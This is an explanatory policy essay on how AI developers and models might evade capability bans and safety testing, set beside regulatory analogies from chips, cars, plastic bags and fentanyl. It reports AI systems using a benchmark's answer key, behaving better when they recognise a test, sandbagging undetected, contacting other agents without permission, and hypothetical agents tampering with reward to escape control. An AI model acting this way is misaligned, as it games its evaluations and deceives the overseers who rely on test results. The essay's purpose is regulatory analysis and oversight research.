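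Cheating can raise a model's capability score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Under a capability ceiling, an inflated score could get a harmless model banned. A developer trying to evade the ceiling would instead want a score that is too low.

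### Weak elicitation and reluctant testing

A tester acting in good faith can miss an ability by asking for it in the wrong way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models tell a test from ordinary use by showing them transcripts of both and asking questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have developed naturally. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes gave results little better than chance on another.

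They solved this by choosing up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set. Using one fixed set for every model understated the models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a regulator requires an identical test for every developer, some models will look weaker than they are, but if testers adapt the test to each model, a developer can complain that they tried harder with its model than with a rival's.

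A developer may also have reasons to test less thoroughly than it could, especially when a high score would make a valuable model unlawful. For example, a model slightly over a legal limit might have a 20% chance of scoring below it on any one run because of random variation. A developer that ran the test five times would then have about a 67% chance of at least one passing score, and could report only that score without falsifying anything.

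Limited time and access can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't compare the two. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI published that conclusion in Astra's system card, so it probably wasn't trying to hide that the testing was weak.

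METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post about Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

Hiring private testers doesn't by itself prevent evasion. *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* (Pierce and Snyder 2012) studies vehicle emissions inspections, where private inspectors can have reasons to pass cars that should fail. An AI testing company that depends on developers for access and repeat business could face similar pressure. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the tester and requiring the developer to hand over the results of every run.

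### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become more common. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voiced such awareness in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. In their own study, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' families they compared.

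Astra's measured rate of evaluation awareness varies with the test. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs. In Apollo's tests, which set up opportunities for deception and sabotage, Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of runs at a lower reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 27.7% of runs at the lower setting.

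A model can recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when Anthropic examined a model's internal representations, it found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of those from a test of destructive coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. Evidence on whether such awareness is rising can also conflict. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found that model more likely than its recent predecessors to voice awareness of being tested, although one set of Anthropic's data suggested the opposite.

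A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a regulator only if it changes the result. The strongest evidence that it can comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, the misbehaviour fell. Recognising the test had therefore made the model behave better than it otherwise would have.

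Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. But the two groups may have contained different tasks, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, the model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but it poured the liquid because it decided that the testers probably wanted it to. When OpenAI excluded every task where either Astra or Sol had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. That suggests much of Astra's improvement was real, although the models may have recognised some tests without saying so.

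*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns against treating different measures of evaluation awareness as interchangeable. A model might be good at recognizing tests but seldom change its behavior when it does. A regulator therefore can't use one awareness score to decide how far to trust every other test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues express the problem as an "evaluation differential", which is the rate of a behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, the safety claim is that a model's rate of scheming in ordinary use is at most 10%, and tests find a rate of 5%. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. Running the same test more often wouldn't reveal this, because an average over test runs contains no information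 about ordinary use.

Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, but a capability threshold depends on the most they can do. A model might stay below a threshold by deliberately underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra can do this without its monitors noticing, at least when told to. The possibility of sandbagging makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score earned honestly is still good evidence that it has one. A separate question is whether testing must eventually fail for the most advanced agents.

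Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test, and the law could forbid them to write it. An AI model, however, can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so an AI version of the ban on defeat devices would have to cover behaviour that the developer didn't design and may not know about.

### Designing around a definition

Legislators can avoid these testing problems by banning a class of models that inspectors can identify from documents. Developers then have a reason to change their models just enough to leave the class.

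The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, shows how little a product may need to change to escape a ban based on a list of features. Besides naming certain guns, the law banned semi-automatic rifles that could take a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher. Such a rifle was banned if it had a pistol grip, bayonet mount and flash suppressor, but legal with only the pistol grip, though it fired the same ammunition just as fast. Manufacturers sold rifles altered in this way throughout the ban.

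Developers could evade an AI law in the same way if it banned models with, say, at least two of long-term memory, internet access and the ability to run code. A developer could ship a model with one of the three and let customers connect the others.

Defining a class by function makes it harder to design around, but leaves more room for dispute about what the class includes. The EPA's rules defined a defeat device broadly, as a design element that makes emission controls less effective in conditions expected in normal driving. The truck engine makers denied that their software met this definition and said that the EPA had known about their designs. Critics complained that the agency had in effect sued the companies for failing a test that it had never written. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) treats the case as an example of regulation through lawsuits. Because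 the companies settled, no court decided whether the software was a defeat device.

The critics have a reasonable concern about fair warning, but the EPA couldn't have listed every possible program in advance. The drafters of an AI ban must also choose between a detailed list and a broad functional definition. A detailed list makes it clear to developers what is banned, but also what to remove to avoid the ban. A broad definition is harder to evade but more likely to lead to lawsuits.

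### Relabelling, splitting and adding abilities later

The crudest way to evade a definition is to call the product something else, which works only if the law relies on a name or a declared purpose. For instance, a company might sell a tool for screening job applicants as a document-search program to avoid the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. Its advertisements and contracts with employers would probably reveal the tool's real purpose. Relabelling would not help under ControlAI's draft UK bill, which defines superintelligence by what a system can do.

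Splitting is harder to deal with because developers often have good reasons to build systems from several parts. Suppose a law bans training with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains one model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then starts a "new" model from its weights and trains that with another 6 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the limit, but the second model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. A law can prevent this by counting all the training behind a model's weights, including earlier runs and runs by other companies.

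A developer can also split abilities between models, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of an autonomous agent paired with a model that contains dangerous biological knowledge. Even tests of several agents can miss some interactions between them. OpenAI measured whether its agents tried to contact independent agents without permission. It had also noticed internally that agents in Codex, its coding tool, contacted other agents working for the same user, but it acknowledges that it didn't measure how often this happens.

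The US government's order against DeepSeek deals with some kinds of splitting by covering the company's affiliates and other companies' tools built on its models. An AI ban could similarly cover any set of models that a company sells or runs together. Such a ban would be much harder to apply to a customer who combined models from unrelated companies.

Finally, a developer can obtain approval for a model and add the forbidden ability afterwards. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI says dots use existing capabilities, and no law stopped it from offering them. But an always-on agent can do things that a model answering one request at a time can't. If officials had approved only the model in early September, they would have had to decide whether to review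 it again.

The tested version of a model may also differ from the one sold. Apollo tested a version of Astra that OpenAI's system card describes as "near-final, representative". This is a sensible way to get results before a release, but under a legal capability ceiling it would let a developer train the model further after the tests. A regulator could require the developer to submit the final weights and repeat the tests after any significant change. The regulator would then have to define "significant", since companies update their models too often to repeat months of testing each time.

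### Which evasions better auditing would stop

An audit is most useful when the developer has hidden a fact that someone else could discover, and least useful when the product complies with a badly written law.

| Evasion | What auditors would need | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only favourable test runs | A complete log of runs, and power to repeat them | Would stop most of it |
| Splitting a training run | Training records and the origin of the weights | Would stop most of it, if the law counts linked runs together |
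| Changing a model after approval | The final weights, notice of changes, and repeat tests | Would stop most of it for models that the developer hosts |
| Relabelling | Contracts, advertisements and records of use | Would expose false descriptions |
| Dividing abilities between models | Power to test models together | Would catch combinations that one company sells |
| Relying on weak elicitation | Skilled testers with time and good tools | Would reduce the error by an unknown amount |
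| Behaving differently in tests | Access to the model's internals and to records of real use | Would catch some cases |
| Removing listed features | No audit would help, because the product is legal | None until legislators change the definition |

Publishing a model's weights weakens several of these checks, because auditors can monitor what the developer does with the model but not what others add after downloading it.

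Models that recognise tests are the hardest case that auditors could still address. METR believes ordinary pre-release testing cannot confirm that a model isn't just getting better at evading monitors. It says this confirmation would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report, and would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour.

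Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, in which testers give a model the same task under test-like and ordinary conditions and limit their safety claims according to how much its behavior differs. This resembles the road test that caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. But TRACE needs a realistic version of ordinary use, and they acknowledge that some tasks exist only as tests. An auditor can compare the code a model writes for a test with the code it writes for a customer, but there should be no ordinary use in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

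## The argument that some AI systems cannot be safely tested

An auditor with a model's final weights and a complete log of its test runs still learns mainly how the model behaves during testing. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) argues that for one class of AI this evidence can't justify permission, so the law should forbid developers to build the most capable members of the class. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent researchers, are among its five authors. The article probably makes the strongest case for a class prohibition over a capability threshold, because it gives a reason why testing might fail for exactly the systems that matter most.

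The class is long-term planning agents. Michael Cohen, the lead author, discussed the definition on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024. An algorithm belongs to the class if its designers built it to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a numerical reward it will keep receiving far into the future. A chess program also plans, but nothing that happens after the game affects its score.

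Cohen and colleagues propose barring developers from building "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

### The argument in four steps

1. A capable long-term planning agent can gain by securing its reward against human interference.
2. A capable enough agent can tell a test from real use.
3. A test is therefore either uninformative, because the agent recognises it and behaves well, or dangerous, because the agent has a real opportunity to escape human control.
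4. A regulator therefore can't base permission on passing a test.

The third step follows from the first two. To learn whether an agent would escape if it could, testers have to make it believe that it can. If they fake the opportunity and the agent is fooled, the test is safe and informative, and they can shut down an agent that tries to escape. But an agent that recognises the fake has a reason to behave well, since passing the test gets it into the real world. Testers could make the opportunity convincing by making it real, but then an agent that takes it may escape.

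The argument depends on the agent planning over a long period. An agent that maximized only its reward during the test would have no reason to behave well for the sake of later reward.

Cohen concedes in the interview that tricking agents may work for some time. He expects it to fail abruptly with the first agent that sees through the trick, and says that years of successful experiments on weaker agents would then be irrelevant.

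The fourth step rules out only treating a passed test as sufficient evidence of safety. A regulator could still refuse permission to an agent that failed. To justify a ban, the argument also needs the claim that no other good evidence of safety exists. Cohen thinks that is true for now. He would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an advanced planner would decline an opportunity to escape.

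### Why an agent might secure its reward

The premise about reward comes from an earlier theoretical paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose a company's computer sends an agent a high number whenever a customer is satisfied. The agent can form two hypotheses, that satisfied customers bring reward or that the number itself does. Its whole history fits both, because satisfied customers and high numbers have always occurred together. It can test which is right by raising the number without satisfying anyone, and if it does, its reward goes up.

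In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind this. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and must seek information when it is worth the effort. It must not rule out in advance that tampering could pay off, and experimenting with its own inputs must not take too much effort. Finally, there must be some course of action through which it could take control. An agent that has secured its reward would then have reason to prevent interruptions. Since the risk of interruption never reaches zero, the agent could always use more energy and resources to reduce that risk. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

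A made-up example shows why the time horizon matters. An agent earns 0.9 units of reward a day by doing its job, and would earn 1 unit a day if it controlled the reward itself. It would earn nothing during the 20 days it needed to take control. Even if success were certain, the agent would earn more by taking control only if it counted rewards over more than 200 days. If the attempt had a 5% chance of failing and leaving the agent with nothing, the figure would rise to 380 days.

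So a developer might avoid the problem by shortening the agent's planning horizon. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about reward in the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so nothing the person later does with the agent's advice can affect that reward. He admits that this would be inconvenient for many commercial uses, because the agent couldn't interact quickly with the outside world. LawZero's *Michael Cohen*, a research profile, describes his work as mostly a search for designs that violate the argument's assumptions, "with some success".

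The most doubtful part of the premise is its inference from how developers train a system to what the system pursues. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on LessWrong, argues against calling every product of reinforcement learning an agent. It recommends the neutral word "policy", because researchers have to study the product to discover whether it plans towards an internal goal. A model could earn high reward in training through many useful habits, without any plan to obtain reward.

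Cohen answers that an agent that considers different explanations of where its reward comes from should perform better in a complicated world, so training for the best performance should favour it. This is plausible but unproven. He also accepts that his assumption about tampering fits people much less well, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked. Nobody understands the brain well enough to explain this difference, so it's hard to be confident whether an advanced AI system would tamper with its reward or refuse to, as many people would.

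The nearest thing to evidence from 2026 is that some AI systems cheated on tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. But a system can cheat without planning to keep control of the scoring afterwards or to stop people from correcting it, and that part of the premise remains untested.

### Whether today's language models are long-term planners

In 2024, Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". They owed most of their ability to imitating human text, which he regards as much safer than reinforcement learning. A model imitating an essayist might make enormous internal calculations, but if it imitates well, the essay will be about as good as a person's. He added that further training could redirect the model's hidden abilities towards another goal, perhaps easily.

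Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and other training after the imitation stage, which weakens his reason for treating language models as mild cases. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn about generalist agents that plan and act across almost every task people can do, and say the leading companies are increasingly focused on building them.

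But being able to complete long tasks doesn't make a model a long-term planner in the required sense. METR's time horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person, not how far ahead the model's goals extend. GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a web browser, and it could have done so without giving any weight to what happened afterwards. A model trained to maximise a business's profits over several years would fit the class much more clearly.

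A regulator could often use training records to decide whether a system meets the definition, because they show what the developer rewarded and over what period. But the records describe how the model was designed, and the danger comes from what it learned. Training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident, and a law about systems "designed" to plan would miss a model that acquired goals this way. The proposed exemption for imitators has a similar weakness, because a model that predicts what people do over months or years has to learn how people pursue their aims.

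Other definitions of the class are looser. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends prohibiting long-term planning agents until developers know how to make them transparent and fully controllable. It defines them as systems that carry out complex, multi-step strategies based on human-assigned rewards and on internal goals that their creators can't see. Many current coding agents carry out multi-step strategies, but inspectors can't establish whether they also have hidden goals. A court applying this definition might therefore be unable to decide whether an ordinary coding agent was legal.

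### How far tests fail

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can respond to signs that it is being evaluated, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish whether it is aligned, because an aligned model and a misaligned one can give the same answers on every test. To show that this can happen in practice, the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to train a model called Chameleon to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when a prompt with the same meaning didn't.

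Chameleon needed no unusual ability, so this kind of double behaviour doesn't require superintelligence. But its makers built the behaviour in deliberately, so it shows that the behaviour is possible, not how often it arises on its own. The theorem also allows tests to be useful. If misaligned models fail more often than aligned ones, a pass is some evidence of alignment, though not proof.

Current models still fail behavioural tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's internal tests. This counts against the view that such tests are already useless, but it doesn't refute Cohen, who predicted that they would work until agents became good enough at recognising them. Models' growing ability to recognise tests also fits his prediction. Because his theory fits both results, it is hard to check, and by the time a clear counterexample could appear, developers might already have built an agent that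 they shouldn't have.

There is better evidence that tests can be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the research model that got onto the internet in September both show that developers can unintentionally give agents a real opportunity to escape human control, so testers can't always choose whether the opportunity is fake or real. Neither incident shows an agent trying to escape that control for good.

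One alternative is to watch agents at work. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) argues that controlled evaluations alone can't show how agents behave in ordinary use, and borrows a method from epidemiology. Researchers enrol a population of agents, follow them as they work, and look for associations between early behaviours and later outcomes. The paper demonstrates the method in two studies, one on safety and one on the reliability of agents' analyses. The method could reveal problems that a short test misses, but it would do little to catch an agent that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity. People must also put the agents to work before they know the results.

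### Measuring ability instead of intentions

The dilemma concerns what an agent would choose to do, while a capability threshold concerns what it can do. Testing ability doesn't require a real opportunity to escape. Testers can ask an agent to break into a practice network that contains nothing of value. If it succeeds, they know it can break into networks like that one, whether or not it believed the network was real.

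An agent could still underperform on purpose, but doing so convincingly takes skill. If developers increase capability in small steps and test each time, they may find a dangerous skill before a model is good enough to hide it. This protection would fail if capability jumped sharply between two models, or if a model learned to hide its skills before acquiring the one the law covers.

The argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that allows a system to be released if it proves trustworthy than against a ceiling on measured ability. A ceiling set well below the level at which an agent could escape control might work without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions.

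It would still take effect only once a model existed. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that somebody could steal or accidentally release a model that its developer had decided to withhold, and that others can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for as little as $200. Both are reasons to act before training, and neither depends on agents being deceptive.

### Looking inside the model

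If inspectors could read an agent's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't need to give it an opportunity to misbehave. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a similar approach, which would measure an agent's "agency" separately from its intelligence, by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. It would use representation engineering, which looks for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthens or weakens them. Regulators could use the measurements to set limits for particular fields, price insurance, or impose an overall ceiling on agency.

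Reliable measurements of a model's internals would answer the strongest part of the argument. The theorem in *Alignment Verifiability* doesn't rule them out, because it covers only behavioural tests. Internal measurements have already revealed things that don't appear in models' outputs. For example, Anthropic found that a model recognised some tests without mentioning it.

This measurement is hard to check. To know that a low agency reading means an agent wouldn't escape, researchers would need to compare readings with what agents do when they really can escape, and nobody can safely make that comparison for the most capable agents. They could validate the method on weaker agents and hope that it also works on stronger ones. A developer that trained its models to get low readings might end up with models that kept their goals but represented them differently. For now, a regulator could reasonably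 refuse permission because of internal evidence, but such evidence is a weak basis for granting it.

### How capable is "sufficiently capable"?

A ban on only the "sufficiently capable" members of a class needs a threshold. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, quotes the one in the *Science* article, under which a system counts as dangerously capable if developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Osogami adds that the article doesn't specify how much is enough and that its only specific criterion is training compute.

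In the interview, Cohen says officials might set the line by listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating the resources and type of training needed to produce them. If, for example, they couldn't rule out those capabilities in a long-term planner trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, a planner trained with twice that amount would be illegal, but a pure imitator trained with the same amount as that planner would be legal. Cohen calls a compute limit crude and doesn't commit to a figure, mentioning both "10 to the 20 something" and "10 to the 30 something".

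The proposal combines a class of systems with a compute threshold. Officials judge capability once for a given level of resources, instead of testing each system, so that the agent has no test to recognise. But their estimate would have to come largely from tests of weaker systems, and it could be too high or too low. Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless agents. He thinks research could narrow it, but he isn't optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary and doesn't think governments can wait for one.

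To support the ban, Cohen and colleagues propose controlling resources through mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that officials could find a prohibited project before it was finished. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this approach suited the period when capability came mostly from larger pretraining runs. Those runs need huge quantities of scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see who is scaling up.

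Osogami agrees that advanced planners could be an existential danger but objects that much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation at inference. He doesn't think a limit on inference compute would solve this. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and several people could run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. It's also unclear what counts as one run when an agent can store its results and use them later. And an agent might find a good plan through a long search, then train itself to produce that plan in a single step with little computation.

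### Defining the class by autonomy

Two other proposals focus on how much an agent does without people. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of control. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, decides how to use tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it beyond constraints that people set in advance. They say nobody should develop agents at this level.

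Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, reviewed research and product marketing and considered 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. They found that many risks grow as people hand over control, and saw no clear benefit from the final step to full autonomy. Their argument applies even to agents that don't scheme to protect their reward. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can get around such limits in ways the developers never considered. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence would require it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over general intelligence.

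The review gives a reasoned survey of risks but does not measure how often they occur. Its definition also depends heavily on the phrase about constraints. Without that phrase, the ban would cover most coding agents, which now routinely write and run programs. With it, the same model might be legal in a locked-down test environment but illegal on an open network. The ban would also forbid a weak model that could run code without restrictions but allow a highly capable planner that could only send emails and transfer money.

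Osogami's proposal would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before it must stop or consult a human. Developers would first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. An agent could then take up to *T* actions in a row once there was enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carried very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence to a regulator for approval. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other software, and leave out internal reasoning.

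| | Long-term planning agents | Fully autonomous agents | Limits on autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule forbids | Building a long-term planner with enough resources to be dangerous | Developing an agent that writes and runs code beyond set constraints | Letting an agent take more consecutive actions than the evidence supports |
| What an inspector would check | Training goals and computation | The agent's tools and permissions | The permitted actions and a log of what the agent did |
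| What it could miss | A planner trained cheaply, or one whose goals arose by accident | A capable planner that uses only fixed tools | Several agents that each stay within the limit |

Osogami acknowledges the problem with several agents. He would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that combine their efforts by chance. He also leaves open how to ensure that an agent stops when it should. One of his suggestions is to have the agent count its own actions, which seems a poor safeguard against an agent that might deceive people.

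Developers would also have little evidence. An agent with 100 possible actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten, so they could observe only a tiny sample and would have to assume that the rest were similar. The sample would also show only how the agent behaves, and Osogami himself warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date, by which time people would have deployed it. Such an agent would build up an excellent safety record and could qualify for a longer limit. A short limit still has an advantage over a test of intentions, because it restricts how much a deceptive agent can do before somebody looks at its work. Under a limit of a few dozen actions, Astra's 29-hour attack on the browser would have needed human approval many times, although 29 hours of useful programming would have needed it too.

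## Substitution: what is built and used instead

A company that can't lawfully build a long-term planner, or let an agent work for 29 hours without approval, will build something else, and its customers will use something else. If these substitutes are about as dangerous as what they replace, the law may do little good even when everyone obeys it and nobody cheats on a test or disguises a product.

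Under a capability threshold, makers build products just below the line because that means giving up the least. When a whole class is banned, demand shifts instead to the nearest thing outside it, which may be a milder version of the banned product or a worse one that the drafters didn't think of. No law has yet kept a frontier model off the market because of what it can do, so the best evidence on these shifts comes from chips, cars, shopping bags and drugs.

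### Chips designed to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export AI chips to China if they exceeded a set level of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with links slowed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

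Slower links between chips reduce performance when thousands of them train one model together, but good engineers can work around much of the loss. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its January 2025 chatbot, on 2,048 H800 chips.

The government dropped the condition about links in October 2023 and relied on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance. But it had more memory and could read from it faster, which helps more with running a model than with training one. The new rule therefore led to a chip that was much weaker for training but still good for inference, at a time when developers were getting more of their models' ability from inference. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still let China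 do AI, she would control that chip the next day. The government did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025, and three months later it said it would grant them.

All three chips were legal because they fell just outside the rule, but the A800 lost little that its buyers cared about, while the H20 lost a lot. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", a maker can avoid it by failing whichever condition requires giving up less. The final version of California's SB 1047 joined conditions on computation and cost in this way.

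### Cars adjusted by a few kilograms

Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier, so adding a little weight to a car just below a step gives it an easier target. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examines every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 a year. Ito and Sallee sorted the models into 10-kilogram bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps, to estimate how many models there would have been at each weight without the steps. The bands at the steps contained more than twice as many models as the bands around them. When the government moved the steps, the clusters moved too, which is hard to explain unless carmakers were choosing weights to suit the rule.

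Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the targets, and are more dangerous to people outside them. The researchers put the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year, which they call a back-of-the-envelope figure. One reason for the sliding scale was that a flat target would have cost makers of large cars far more to meet than makers of small ones.

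The carmakers had adjusted a secondary number in the rule, not the one the government was trying to improve. AI laws contain secondary numbers too, such as SB 53's revenue threshold. Evidence on whether firms stay small to avoid regulation is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite one study that found livestock farms did so and another, on the Clean Air Act, that found no sign of it. A leading AI company is unlikely to turn down revenue to escape a reporting duty, but it might do so to keep its best model.

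Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, found even finer adjustments in the United States, where the tax on new cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. Among 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009, 150 had ratings just on the lower-tax side of a step and 99 just on the higher-tax side. If the two were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about seven times in 10,000. The paper found no such pattern among cars efficient enough to escape the tax, or among light trucks, which are exempt. Carmakers can gain the last tenth of a mile per gallon with a low-friction oil, a smoother underside or a gearbox that makes the driver skip from first gear to fourth.

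An even split would have put about 125 models on each side, so carmakers seem to have moved only about 25 of the 1,221. That suggests a threshold mostly affects products already close to it. Sallee and Slemrod calculate that society lost more than it gained from these small adjustments.

A ceiling on AI capability could have a similar effect. Suppose the law forbids models that score above 50 on a test of cyberattacks, and a developer adjusts a model that would have scored 52 until it scores 49. This reduces the danger very little if danger rises gradually with the score, but it could reduce it a great deal if a novice becomes able to finish an attack at roughly 50. Developers who aim for 49 also leave almost no margin for error in the test, and slightly better prompting may raise the model's score above 50 again. A regulator that expects this should set the ceiling some way below the level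 that worries it.

### Bags, and what people used them for

The most careful measurements of substitution after a class ban concern plastic shopping bags. Many Californian cities and counties banned thin plastic carryout bags at different times between 2008 and 2015, so an economist could compare shops already under a ban with shops where one was still to come. *Bag “Leakage”* (Taylor, 2017), an early draft of such a study, used monthly sales from 201 stores. Sales of small bin bags were steady before the bans and jumped in the month that a ban began. Sales of sandwich bags and freezer bags, which are poor replacements for a shopping bag, showed no lasting rise.

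The final version of Taylor's *Bag leakage* (2019) used sales data from 546 retailers, according to Chicago Booth, the business school that provides the data. It finds that the bans removed 40 million pounds of plastic carryout bags a year, while purchases of bin bags rose by 12 million pounds. Sales of small bin bags rose by 120%, medium ones by 64% and tall ones by 6%. People had been reusing 12% to 22% of their carryout bags as bin liners, and they bought replacements when the free bags disappeared.

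So other bags replaced 30% of the eliminated plastic by weight. A later Californian study found a similar pattern. The University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales* reports that sales of 4-gallon bin bags rose 55% to 75% and sales of 8-gallon bags rose 87% to 110%, while sales of 13-gallon bags barely changed. Counting only carryout bags would overstate the benefit, but the bans still reduced the total weight of plastic.

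In 2015 Chicago banned single-use plastic bags less than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) thick but left all other disposable bags alone (Homonoff, Kao and colleagues, 2020). Shops and shoppers switched to thicker plastic bags, and according to a report by the City of Philadelphia, this increased pollution. Chicago repealed the ban and from 2017 taxed every disposable bag, paper or plastic, at 7 cents, which left shoppers fewer untaxed alternatives.

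Manufacturers sometimes invent a product to fit a gap in the rules. Sallee and Slemrod retell how Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back.

### Drugs one molecule away from the law

Drug makers can do the same with molecules. US law has for decades controlled fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. Illicit suppliers responded by altering the molecule slightly and selling the new substance until the Drug Enforcement Administration listed that one too. Prosecutors could argue that an unlisted drug was substantially similar to a listed one, but they had to prove it case by case.

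In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all "fentanyl-related substances" as a class. The order lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covers any substance, not already listed separately, that differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways. A chemist can tell whether a substance belongs to the class from its structure alone, without knowing its effects. Congress made the class ban permanent in July 2025.

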